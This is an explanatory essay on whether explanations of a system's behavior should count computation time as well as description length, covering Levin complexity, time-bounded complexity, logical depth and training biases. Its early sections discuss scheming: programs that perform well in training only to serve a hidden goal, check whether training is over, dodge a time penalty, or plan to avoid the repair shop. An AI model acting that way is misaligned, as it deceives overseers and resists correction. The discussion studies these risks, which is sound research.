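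A reader pointed out that this proof works for any property of a circuit, not just harmful behavior. The proof transfers the property from a set of tasks to one merged task, but it doesn't show that any smallest circuit searches. Another reader doubted that a smallest circuit would search, since a program selected for speed should contain the result of a search instead of the search itself. Hubinger replied that stored answers become too bulky when there are enough tasks. For example, a procedure that moves downhill step by step would be hard to beat at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function.

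### Worst-case and average running time

A time penalty can depend on the most computation a program uses on any input or on the average it uses over the training inputs. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* points out that under a worst-case penalty, a program can use extra time on easy inputs without increasing its penalty, as long as it stays within the time it needs for the hardest input.

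Suppose one of the robot's 1,000 jobs needs 2^30 steps and the others need 2^20 each. On every easy job, the robot could spend another 2^20 steps on something unrelated to the delivery, such as planning how to avoid the repair shop. The worst case would still be 2^30 steps, so a worst-case penalty would not change. The average would rise from about 2.1 million steps to 3.2 million. A penalty of one bit per million steps would then rise by about one bit per job. A penalty equal to the logarithm of the average would rise by only about 0.6 bits in total, so even an average-case penalty would do little to discourage the extra computation if it were logarithmic.

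Developers could impose a worst-case penalty by letting a network run repeatedly on its own output and slowly raising the number of runs until it performs well enough. For an average-case penalty, they could attach output stages to earlier layers and penalize late answers. A network already pursuing a different goal might get around this penalty by delaying a key part of the task to gain more time.

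Either penalty can favor programs that work only on the training data. In an example from *Musings on the Speed Prior*, also by Hubinger, a program learns to predict spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres collide only with close neighbors during training, the fastest program checks only for those collisions and fails once the spheres mix. A short program would apply one rule to every pair. More varied training data would help. Testing the finished program may not help much because, as a reader of *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* objected, the programs that pass could be the same lookup tables with a few more entries.

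### Does speed rule out extra reasoning?

A program might do well in training only because doing well serves some other goal. It would then need to reason about matters outside its task. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a suitable combination of penalties on length and time would disfavor such programs. It compares three programs, all of which search:

| Program | What it stores | Extra reasoning on each input |
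|---|---|---|
| Plain | A goal close to what training rewards | None |
| Calculating | A simpler, unrelated goal | Works out that doing well in training serves this goal, and what doing well requires |
| Checking | Both goals | Checks whether training is over |

The checking program is longer and slower than the plain one, so both penalties count against it. The calculating program is shorter than the plain one but slower, so the comparison depends on the exchange rate between length and time. The essay's intuition is that storing a fact usually adds less to the total penalty than rediscovering it, because rediscovering it also requires considering wrong candidates. The essay doesn't specify the exchange rate but proposes measuring it.

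Levin complexity counts each doubling of running time as one bit, so it often doesn't select against search. If the simpler goal saves 10 bits, the calculating program has the lower total unless its extra reasoning makes it at least 1,024 times as slow as the plain program. Reasoning that takes as long as the task doubles the running time and so adds one bit. A commenter suggested that the reasoning might take much less time than that, since a capable system already has to work out most of what the task requires. A penalty proportional to running time could still favor the plain program.

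The essay acknowledges that memory weakens the claim further. A system that remembers earlier tasks can work out once that it should do well and then look up the conclusion. *Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that a network might search for algorithms while it runs. The fastest such search finds algorithms that are easy to find, which tend to be simple, so the time penalty may never have applied to the algorithm that ends up choosing the actions. Another commenter doubted that training produces programs with a separate goal and optimizer. The essay's author replied that the three programs were a simplification and that the argument didn't depend on such a separation.

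In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith compares the computation needed for extra reasoning with the parameters needed to store a more complicated goal. His example is a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 successive steps. If the extra reasoning takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1 percent of the computation. Storing the more complicated goal might take one million of a trillion parameters, or 0.0001 percent. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the reasoning is the greater burden.

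Under Levin complexity, the same figures give the opposite result. A million parameters at 16 bits each add 16 million bits, while running 0.1 percent longer adds about 0.0014 bits. Carlsmith's percentages instead suggest what share of each resource is taken from the network's actual task, and that share may be more relevant when the network's size and depth are fixed. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could be too small to matter unless training optimizes very hard.

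### Proofs and evidence about real training

Carlsmith notes that claims that training favors simplicity are often "problematically vague", because it is unclear what simplicity means and how training selects for it. Two mathematical results give precise versions of the claim, with opposite implications for search.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly for as long as they need. Developers commonly use weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Musat proved that, for parameters of fixed precision, the smallest possible size of the parameters of a network that computes a function f is proportional to

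K(f) / log K(f)

in the limit of large K(f). Running time doesn't appear in this formula. If training always found the smallest parameters, it would favor a short planner over a long table, however slow the planner was.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, which have a set number of layers, each adding its result to its input. For functions that are hard enough to approximate, the paper relates a weighted sum of the network's parameters to the size of the circuit needed to approximate the function. Each operation counts toward this size, so the measure favors tables over long searches. The correspondence is loose, since minimizing the sum guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest circuit's size. The robot's crude planner takes much longer to run than its description is long, and Jacot notes that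 the smallest circuit predicts worse than the shortest program mainly on tasks with solutions of this kind.

Both theorems describe the best possible parameters, but neither proves that training finds them. Training usually uses gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each meant to reduce the network's errors. Musat also found that drawing the parameters at random doesn't reproduce a preference for short programs in looped networks. Depending on the distribution, either almost none of the networks have small parameters or almost none ever produce output.

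Experiments support a preference for short descriptions in some settings. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as compression, where a more complex rule is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data enough. As the amount of data grew, the networks in the experiments moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features, as an ideal compressor would. The theory has no term for running time.

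The training method also affects the size of the circuit a network learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports experiments with networks that learned addition modulo 31, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. To find the smallest working part of each network, the researchers removed neurons until accuracy on new problems fell to 95 percent. With the same network design, a different learning rule made this part 2.4 times as large when measured by one removal method and 12 times as large when measured by another. Gradient descent therefore doesn't automatically find the smallest circuit, even for simple arithmetic.

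Experiments on network size give only limited evidence about speed. Networks just large enough to fit their training data often generalize badly, and *Musings on the Speed Prior* cites this as a warning against selecting for speed. A reader replied that these experiments vary a network's width, while its running time depends mainly on its depth.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that ordinary training is more like a hard limit on computation than a penalty for each step. A network might have 50 successive steps and a fixed amount of memory, and training selects the parameters that perform best within those limits. Finishing early brings no advantage, but a search uses up steps that could go into a better direct policy. The essay therefore predicts search mainly where there are few shortcuts, as in randomly generated mazes. This is a conjecture about search that evaluates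 many candidates. The researcher John Wentworth replied that general problem solving can also work through subproblems and analogies, which need far fewer evaluations.

The chess and Sokoban networks fit neither extreme, because they plan ahead but show no clear signs of comparing many candidates. Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well without a separate search would plausibly have to learn something like search itself. The look-ahead in Leela's network partly supports this prediction. Researchers could test the effect of a time penalty directly by retraining the Sokoban network with a penalty for each round of computation and checking whether it still forms plans.

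## Arguments for and against counting computation

For 1,000 jobs, the delivery robot's goal, map and planner take 500 bits and about 2^40 steps, while its table takes 20,000 bits and about 20,000 steps. An observer who favors fast explanations needs a reason to do so, because this changes only how the explanations rank, whereas a training process that favors fast programs changes what a robot runs. People who would count the steps appeal to what the system could have computed or to what an observer can use, while people who would ignore them usually appeal to what makes an explanation plausible.

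### Plausibility and ad hoc assumptions

Bennett's argument for ignoring running time has three premises:

1. The programs that output an object correspond to the possible explanations of a phenomenon.
2. If a program is compressible by s bits, the corresponding explanation contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions.
3. A long computation that leads from the assumptions to the phenomenon is not itself an assumption.

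It follows that the shortest program is the most plausible explanation, however long it takes to run. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett introduces this conclusion with "if one accepts", so readers are free to reject it.

The correspondence between programs and explanations depends on universal computers being able to carry out any formal deduction and, Bennett presumes, simulate any physical process. The presumption is easy to accept in the robot's case, since a computer could simulate the robot, the depot and the roads.

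The premise about ad hoc assumptions is convincing when the question is where the routes came from. Anyone who thinks the table arose without a search has to accept 20,000 turns as coincidences, although a 500-bit program would produce them all. Glass (2023) proposes a similar criterion in *Information and Explanatory Goodness*, under which an explanation is good if it removes more complexity from what it explains than it adds. If we measure complexity by program length, the goal, map and planner add 500 bits and remove nearly 20,000, while the table adds about as much as it removes. Glass's account is Bayesian, so running time would matter only if it made an explanation less probable.

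But a robot may actually run a highly compressible program. The table robot's program is compressible by 19,500 bits, and an engineer who opens the robot will still find it there. The ad hoc assumptions concern how the table came to exist, so Bennett's argument supports the short goal as an account of where the routes came from, but not of how this robot chooses its turns.

The view that a long deduction should not count against a hypothesis has respectable support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Einstein's view that science aims to deduce as many facts as possible from as few hypotheses as possible, which sets no limit on the length of the deductions. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, explicitly prefers the most economical hypothesis even when the path from it to the phenomena is long and complicated.

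The speed prior rests on the opposite view. If a machine with limited resources produced the data, explaining the data by a long computation requires assuming that the machine had the resources to run it. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who simulates all universes in the fastest possible way, so observers most likely find themselves in a simulation that computes them quickly. We cannot inspect the Great Programmer's resources, but there are records of which computers were available for a robot built at a depot, and it would be odd to ignore that information.

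Bennett also describes cases in which the shortest program doesn't retrace an object's actual history. Suppose a cellular automaton has run for so long that its state looks random. A program that repeats the history has to contain the exact number of steps. For a state of n bits, that number takes about n bits to write, so the program is no shorter than one that contains the state and prints it. Similarly, if the depot's staff copied the table by hand thousands of times and made a few mistakes each time, the routes would eventually look random, and the goal behind the original table would no longer shorten their description.

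The opposite error is also possible, because something that seems to have a long history could be a chance fluctuation. An extreme example is a Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories that forms by accident in a universe at thermal equilibrium. Bennett points out that the inhabitants of any universe that will reach equilibrium can trust their inferences about the past only if they assume, without support from observation, that they live unusually early in its history.

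### True explanations that take long to compute

A simpler argument against counting computation, which doesn't depend on Bennett's account of plausibility, is that some true explanations take an enormous amount of computation to work out, and a good measure should not rank a false explanation above a true one merely because the true one is slow. In the Game of Life, for example, the rule for single cells is a true explanation of everything that happens on the grid, however much computation an observer has. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an observer with unlimited computation can simply run the rule, while an observer with limited computation would learn which kinds of objects emerge and how they behave.

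The damage to a measure depends on how heavily it penalizes computation time. Levin complexity penalizes time so lightly that even the 10^18 cell updates in Dennett's chess example hardly matter, but a limit of 2^50 steps would exclude the rule altogether.

Physics is a harder case for counting computation. Schmidhuber used the speed prior to predict that large-scale quantum computation will not work well, because it would require too many computational resources. With known general methods, the time needed to simulate a quantum computer on an ordinary one grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits. For several thousand quantum bits, even a logarithmic penalty on running time could add several thousand bits to a theory's complexity. If such machines work and no faster simulation exists, that penalty would count heavily against a true theory. Choosing a quantum computer as the reference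 machine would avoid this, but the choice would depend on already knowing which physics is true.

### The exchange rate between steps and bits

A score that combines length and time needs an exchange rate between them. If nothing about the robot determines this rate, a ranking that depends on it reflects the observer's choice rather than the robot's behavior. Complexity theory has no standard rate. *Stochastic Process Turing Machines* (2024) describes a "zoo" of measures that grew out of Kolmogorov complexity, including Levin complexity, resource-bounded complexity and logical depth, which treat time in different ways.

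Still, some rates have a justification. Levin's rate reflects the time universal search needs, so it suits someone who has to find a description by trying all programs. An observer who already knows the goal doesn't have to search for it. A clerk who pays for the electricity has a reason to charge a fixed amount per step.

The choice may also make no difference. Suppose each doubling of the running time adds w bits. The crude planner takes about 2^25.7 times as many steps as the table, whatever the number of jobs m, so the goal-plus-planner description has the lower total when

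w < (20m − 500) / 25.7.

At 26 jobs, the goal beats the table only if the penalty w is below 0.78 bits per doubling of computation time, so Levin's rate of 1 favors the table and half that rate favors the goal. At 1,000 jobs, every rate up to about 760 bits per doubling favors the goal. If the penalty is instead proportional to time, the table wins at 1,000 jobs when the penalty exceeds one bit per 55 million steps. The objection is therefore serious near the crossover and for proportional penalties, but it hardly matters with a logarithmic penalty and many jobs.

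Some measures implicitly trade description length against computation at a fixed rate, which is easy to overlook. Bennett notes that circuit size counts gates as computation, although a designer also puts information into a circuit by choosing the gates and their positions. Bennett's remedy is to have the input's size determine the layout, so that all the description has to go into the input.

### What the system could have computed

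The best reason to count computation is that actual machines can do only a limited amount of it. A description can be a system's mechanism only if the system carries out the computation in it. If the description needs more steps than the system can perform before it acts, the system must be doing something else. For example, a robot that performs a billion steps per second and has a millisecond to choose each route can use about 2^20 steps. The crude planner needs 2^30, so this robot isn't running it.

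B is easy to determine for a known processor. For an unknown one, physics sets an upper limit of about 10^51 operations per second per kilogram, according to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. A ten-kilogram robot could therefore perform at most about 2^173 operations in a second. If each route took 300 bits to describe and 2^10 steps to check, a brute-force search would need 2^310 steps, more than any such robot could perform.

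It is much harder to show that the goal itself doesn't fit the budget. The faster planner serves the same goal in 2^15 steps, well within the robot's millisecond. Excluding the goal as part of the mechanism would require a proof that no planner for it is fast enough, and complexity theorists can rarely prove such claims.

Even if no planner fits, the goal may still explain the behavior, because evolution or training can do the computation earlier. An animal may react within milliseconds in a way that took many generations of selection to develop. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level without learning from human games. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, but the resulting network is large. The training process correctly explains where the network came from, but the network can't be rerunning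 it to evaluate a position, because that would be far too slow.

A claim about origins therefore needs a larger budget that includes every computer and creature that contributed to the behavior, but this budget is still finite. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the physical limit since the Earth formed, would have completed about 2^309 operations, slightly fewer than brute force needs to find a single 300-bit route. If a robot kept taking the shortest of 2^300 routes, someone or something must almost certainly have found a better method than brute force. We would then have reason to replace the planner in the description and keep the goal.

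### What an observer can use

Another argument for counting computation is that an explanation of behavior should let an observer predict actions, and the observer must decode a goal into actions before using it to predict them. If decoding takes more steps than the observer can perform, the goal explains nothing to that observer, while a long table of actions might explain a great deal.

Requiring that a goal be used to predict actions is too narrow, since a customer can predict a parcel's arrival from the goal without working out the route. But knowing the goal improves on a prediction from past arrivals only when circumstances change, such as when the customer moves to a new address.

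It is also too strong to claim that a goal predicts no actions unless the observer can decode it completely. Finzi and colleagues measure how much an observer with limited computation can learn from data. In the notation of *Compositional Objectives* (2026), the time-bounded description length is

MDL_T(D) = min { ℓ(P) + E[−log p_P(D)] },

where the minimum covers all programs P that meet the time limit T, p_P(D) is the probability that P gives to the data D, and E is the average over the data that might occur. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program "epiplexity" and treat it as the structure the observer can extract. The other term is what remains unpredictable.

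Suppose three clerks watch the robot carry out 1,000 jobs. The first can perform 2^10 steps per job, which is too few for any search, so all 20,000 turns look random to this clerk. The second can perform 2^20 steps per job, and can't predict the first ten turns of a route, but after seeing them can search the 2^10 ways to complete it and predict the other ten. For this clerk, the goal, map and planner take 500 bits to describe, and the unpredictable turns take 10,000. The third can perform 2^30 steps per job and predict every turn before the robot leaves. The goal's predictive value therefore increases gradually with the amount of computation the observer can do.

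Long descriptions can be unusable too, since a clerk with an ordinary computer couldn't store a table with an entry for every possible history of the robot.

The argument is more persuasive when the direct description is moderately long. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero's network contains little information beyond the rules of the game and the learning algorithm. Finzi and colleagues think this measure misses what the program has learned. Someone who needs a good move in the next minute would rather have the network than the rules, but that preference reflects the observer's needs rather than a property of the system.

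### Whether goals need a model of computation

Both sides assume that it makes sense to write an explanation as a program. One can object that explaining behavior by a goal doesn't naturally involve any particular model of computation. Someone who says a cat wants to go out isn't describing a program, and choosing a Turing machine on which to measure the cat's goal seems arbitrary. A machine with different basic operations could reverse the ranking of two explanations. Complexity theorists often avoid this problem by studying how the computation required grows over an endless series of larger problems, but the cat is a single case and has no such series to study.

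The objection applies to length as well as time, so it gives no reason to count one and ignore the other. It is also somewhat weaker when the owner uses the goal to predict which door the cat will go to, because working that out is a computation even if no one writes it as a program.

Counting computation still requires a unit, however. The robot's processor has a fixed set of instructions, so 2^30 steps is a definite amount of work, but nobody knows what should count as one step in the brain of a cat or its owner. A Levin complexity of 540 bits is therefore meaningful for the robot, while the same figure for a cat would look far more precise than it is.

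On every machine, the robot's table becomes longer than its goal-plus-planner description once the robot has enough jobs, but this doesn't determine which is shorter for a robot with ten jobs. An analysis can also leave the lengths and amounts of computation unspecified and show how the ranking depends on them, as the formula for w does.

### The curve of length against time

A fuller version of the same idea is to plot time-limited complexity, K^t, which is the length of the shortest description that runs within time limit t. The curve never rises as t increases, because a program that meets one limit also meets every longer one. It starts at the shortest limit that leaves enough time to print the object and eventually falls to K, the length of the shortest description with no time limit.

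One can plot the programs already known for the robot's 1,000 jobs by length and number of steps. The crude planner allows many compromises between the two, since a program can store the first few turns of each route and search for the rest. The faster planner's program is 600 bits long and runs for about 2^25 steps.

| Limit on total steps | Shortest known program without the faster planner | Shortest known program with the faster planner |
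|---|---|---|
| 2^15 | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| 2^21 | 19,500 bits | 19,500 bits |
| 2^24 | 16,500 bits | 16,500 bits |
| 2^25 | 15,500 bits | 600 bits |
| 2^30 | 10,500 bits | 600 bits |
| 2^35 | 5,500 bits | 600 bits |
| 2^40 | 500 bits | 500 bits |

Without the faster planner, the curve falls by 1,000 bits, one for each job, every time the number of steps doubles from 2^21 onward. Brute force produces this slope. With the faster planner, the curve drops by 15,900 bits between 2^24 and 2^25 steps.

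A drop this steep shows that a short method can replace thousands of stored bits, and that it works far better than brute force. The position of the drop shows how much computation the method needs. But the method may have nothing to do with a goal, since the curve for the digits of pi presumably also drops steeply. If the robot's routes share enough stretches of road for the 5,000-bit network to reproduce them, the curve has a drop at 2^22 steps, which is enough to run the network. Finding out whether a goal is involved requires examining the program at the bottom of the drop.

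Each single score can be read off this curve in a different way. A hard time limit selects one point on it, and Levin complexity selects the point where length plus log t is smallest. Logical depth roughly reverses the axes, taking a number of bits above the minimum length and giving the time needed.

Changing the reference machine changes the curve, but a large drop remains. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, note that a program that finishes within d steps on one machine has a counterpart on the other that is at most a fixed number of bits longer and finishes within g(d) steps, where g is a computable function. The change therefore stretches the curve along the time axis and moves it up or down by a limited amount. Even if the slowdown squares the running time, the robot's drop is thousands of bits.

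Nobody can be sure of having drawn the whole curve, because a level stretch doesn't show that the curve has reached K. Antunes and colleagues proved that allowing a program to be compressible by one more bit can reduce an object's logical depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the object's length. Their argument uses strings that take an incomputably long time to produce from their shortest programs. A program that contains such a string of n bits is fast and only slightly longer than n bits. Moving from the shortest program to this one saves an enormous amount of time and adds at most about n bits, so at least one of those bits must account for an enormous share of the saving. The same reasoning applies to the curve, which can stay level for longer than any general method could predict and then fall again.

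Such late drops matter little for a claim about an actual robot, because no process on Earth has had more than about 2^309 steps to produce its behavior. The part of the curve below that limit is more relevant, and it includes descriptions that a comparison of only the goal and the table leaves out. For example, a robot that can spend 2^20 steps on each job could store the first ten turns of every route and plan the other ten, using the 10,500-bit program in the table.
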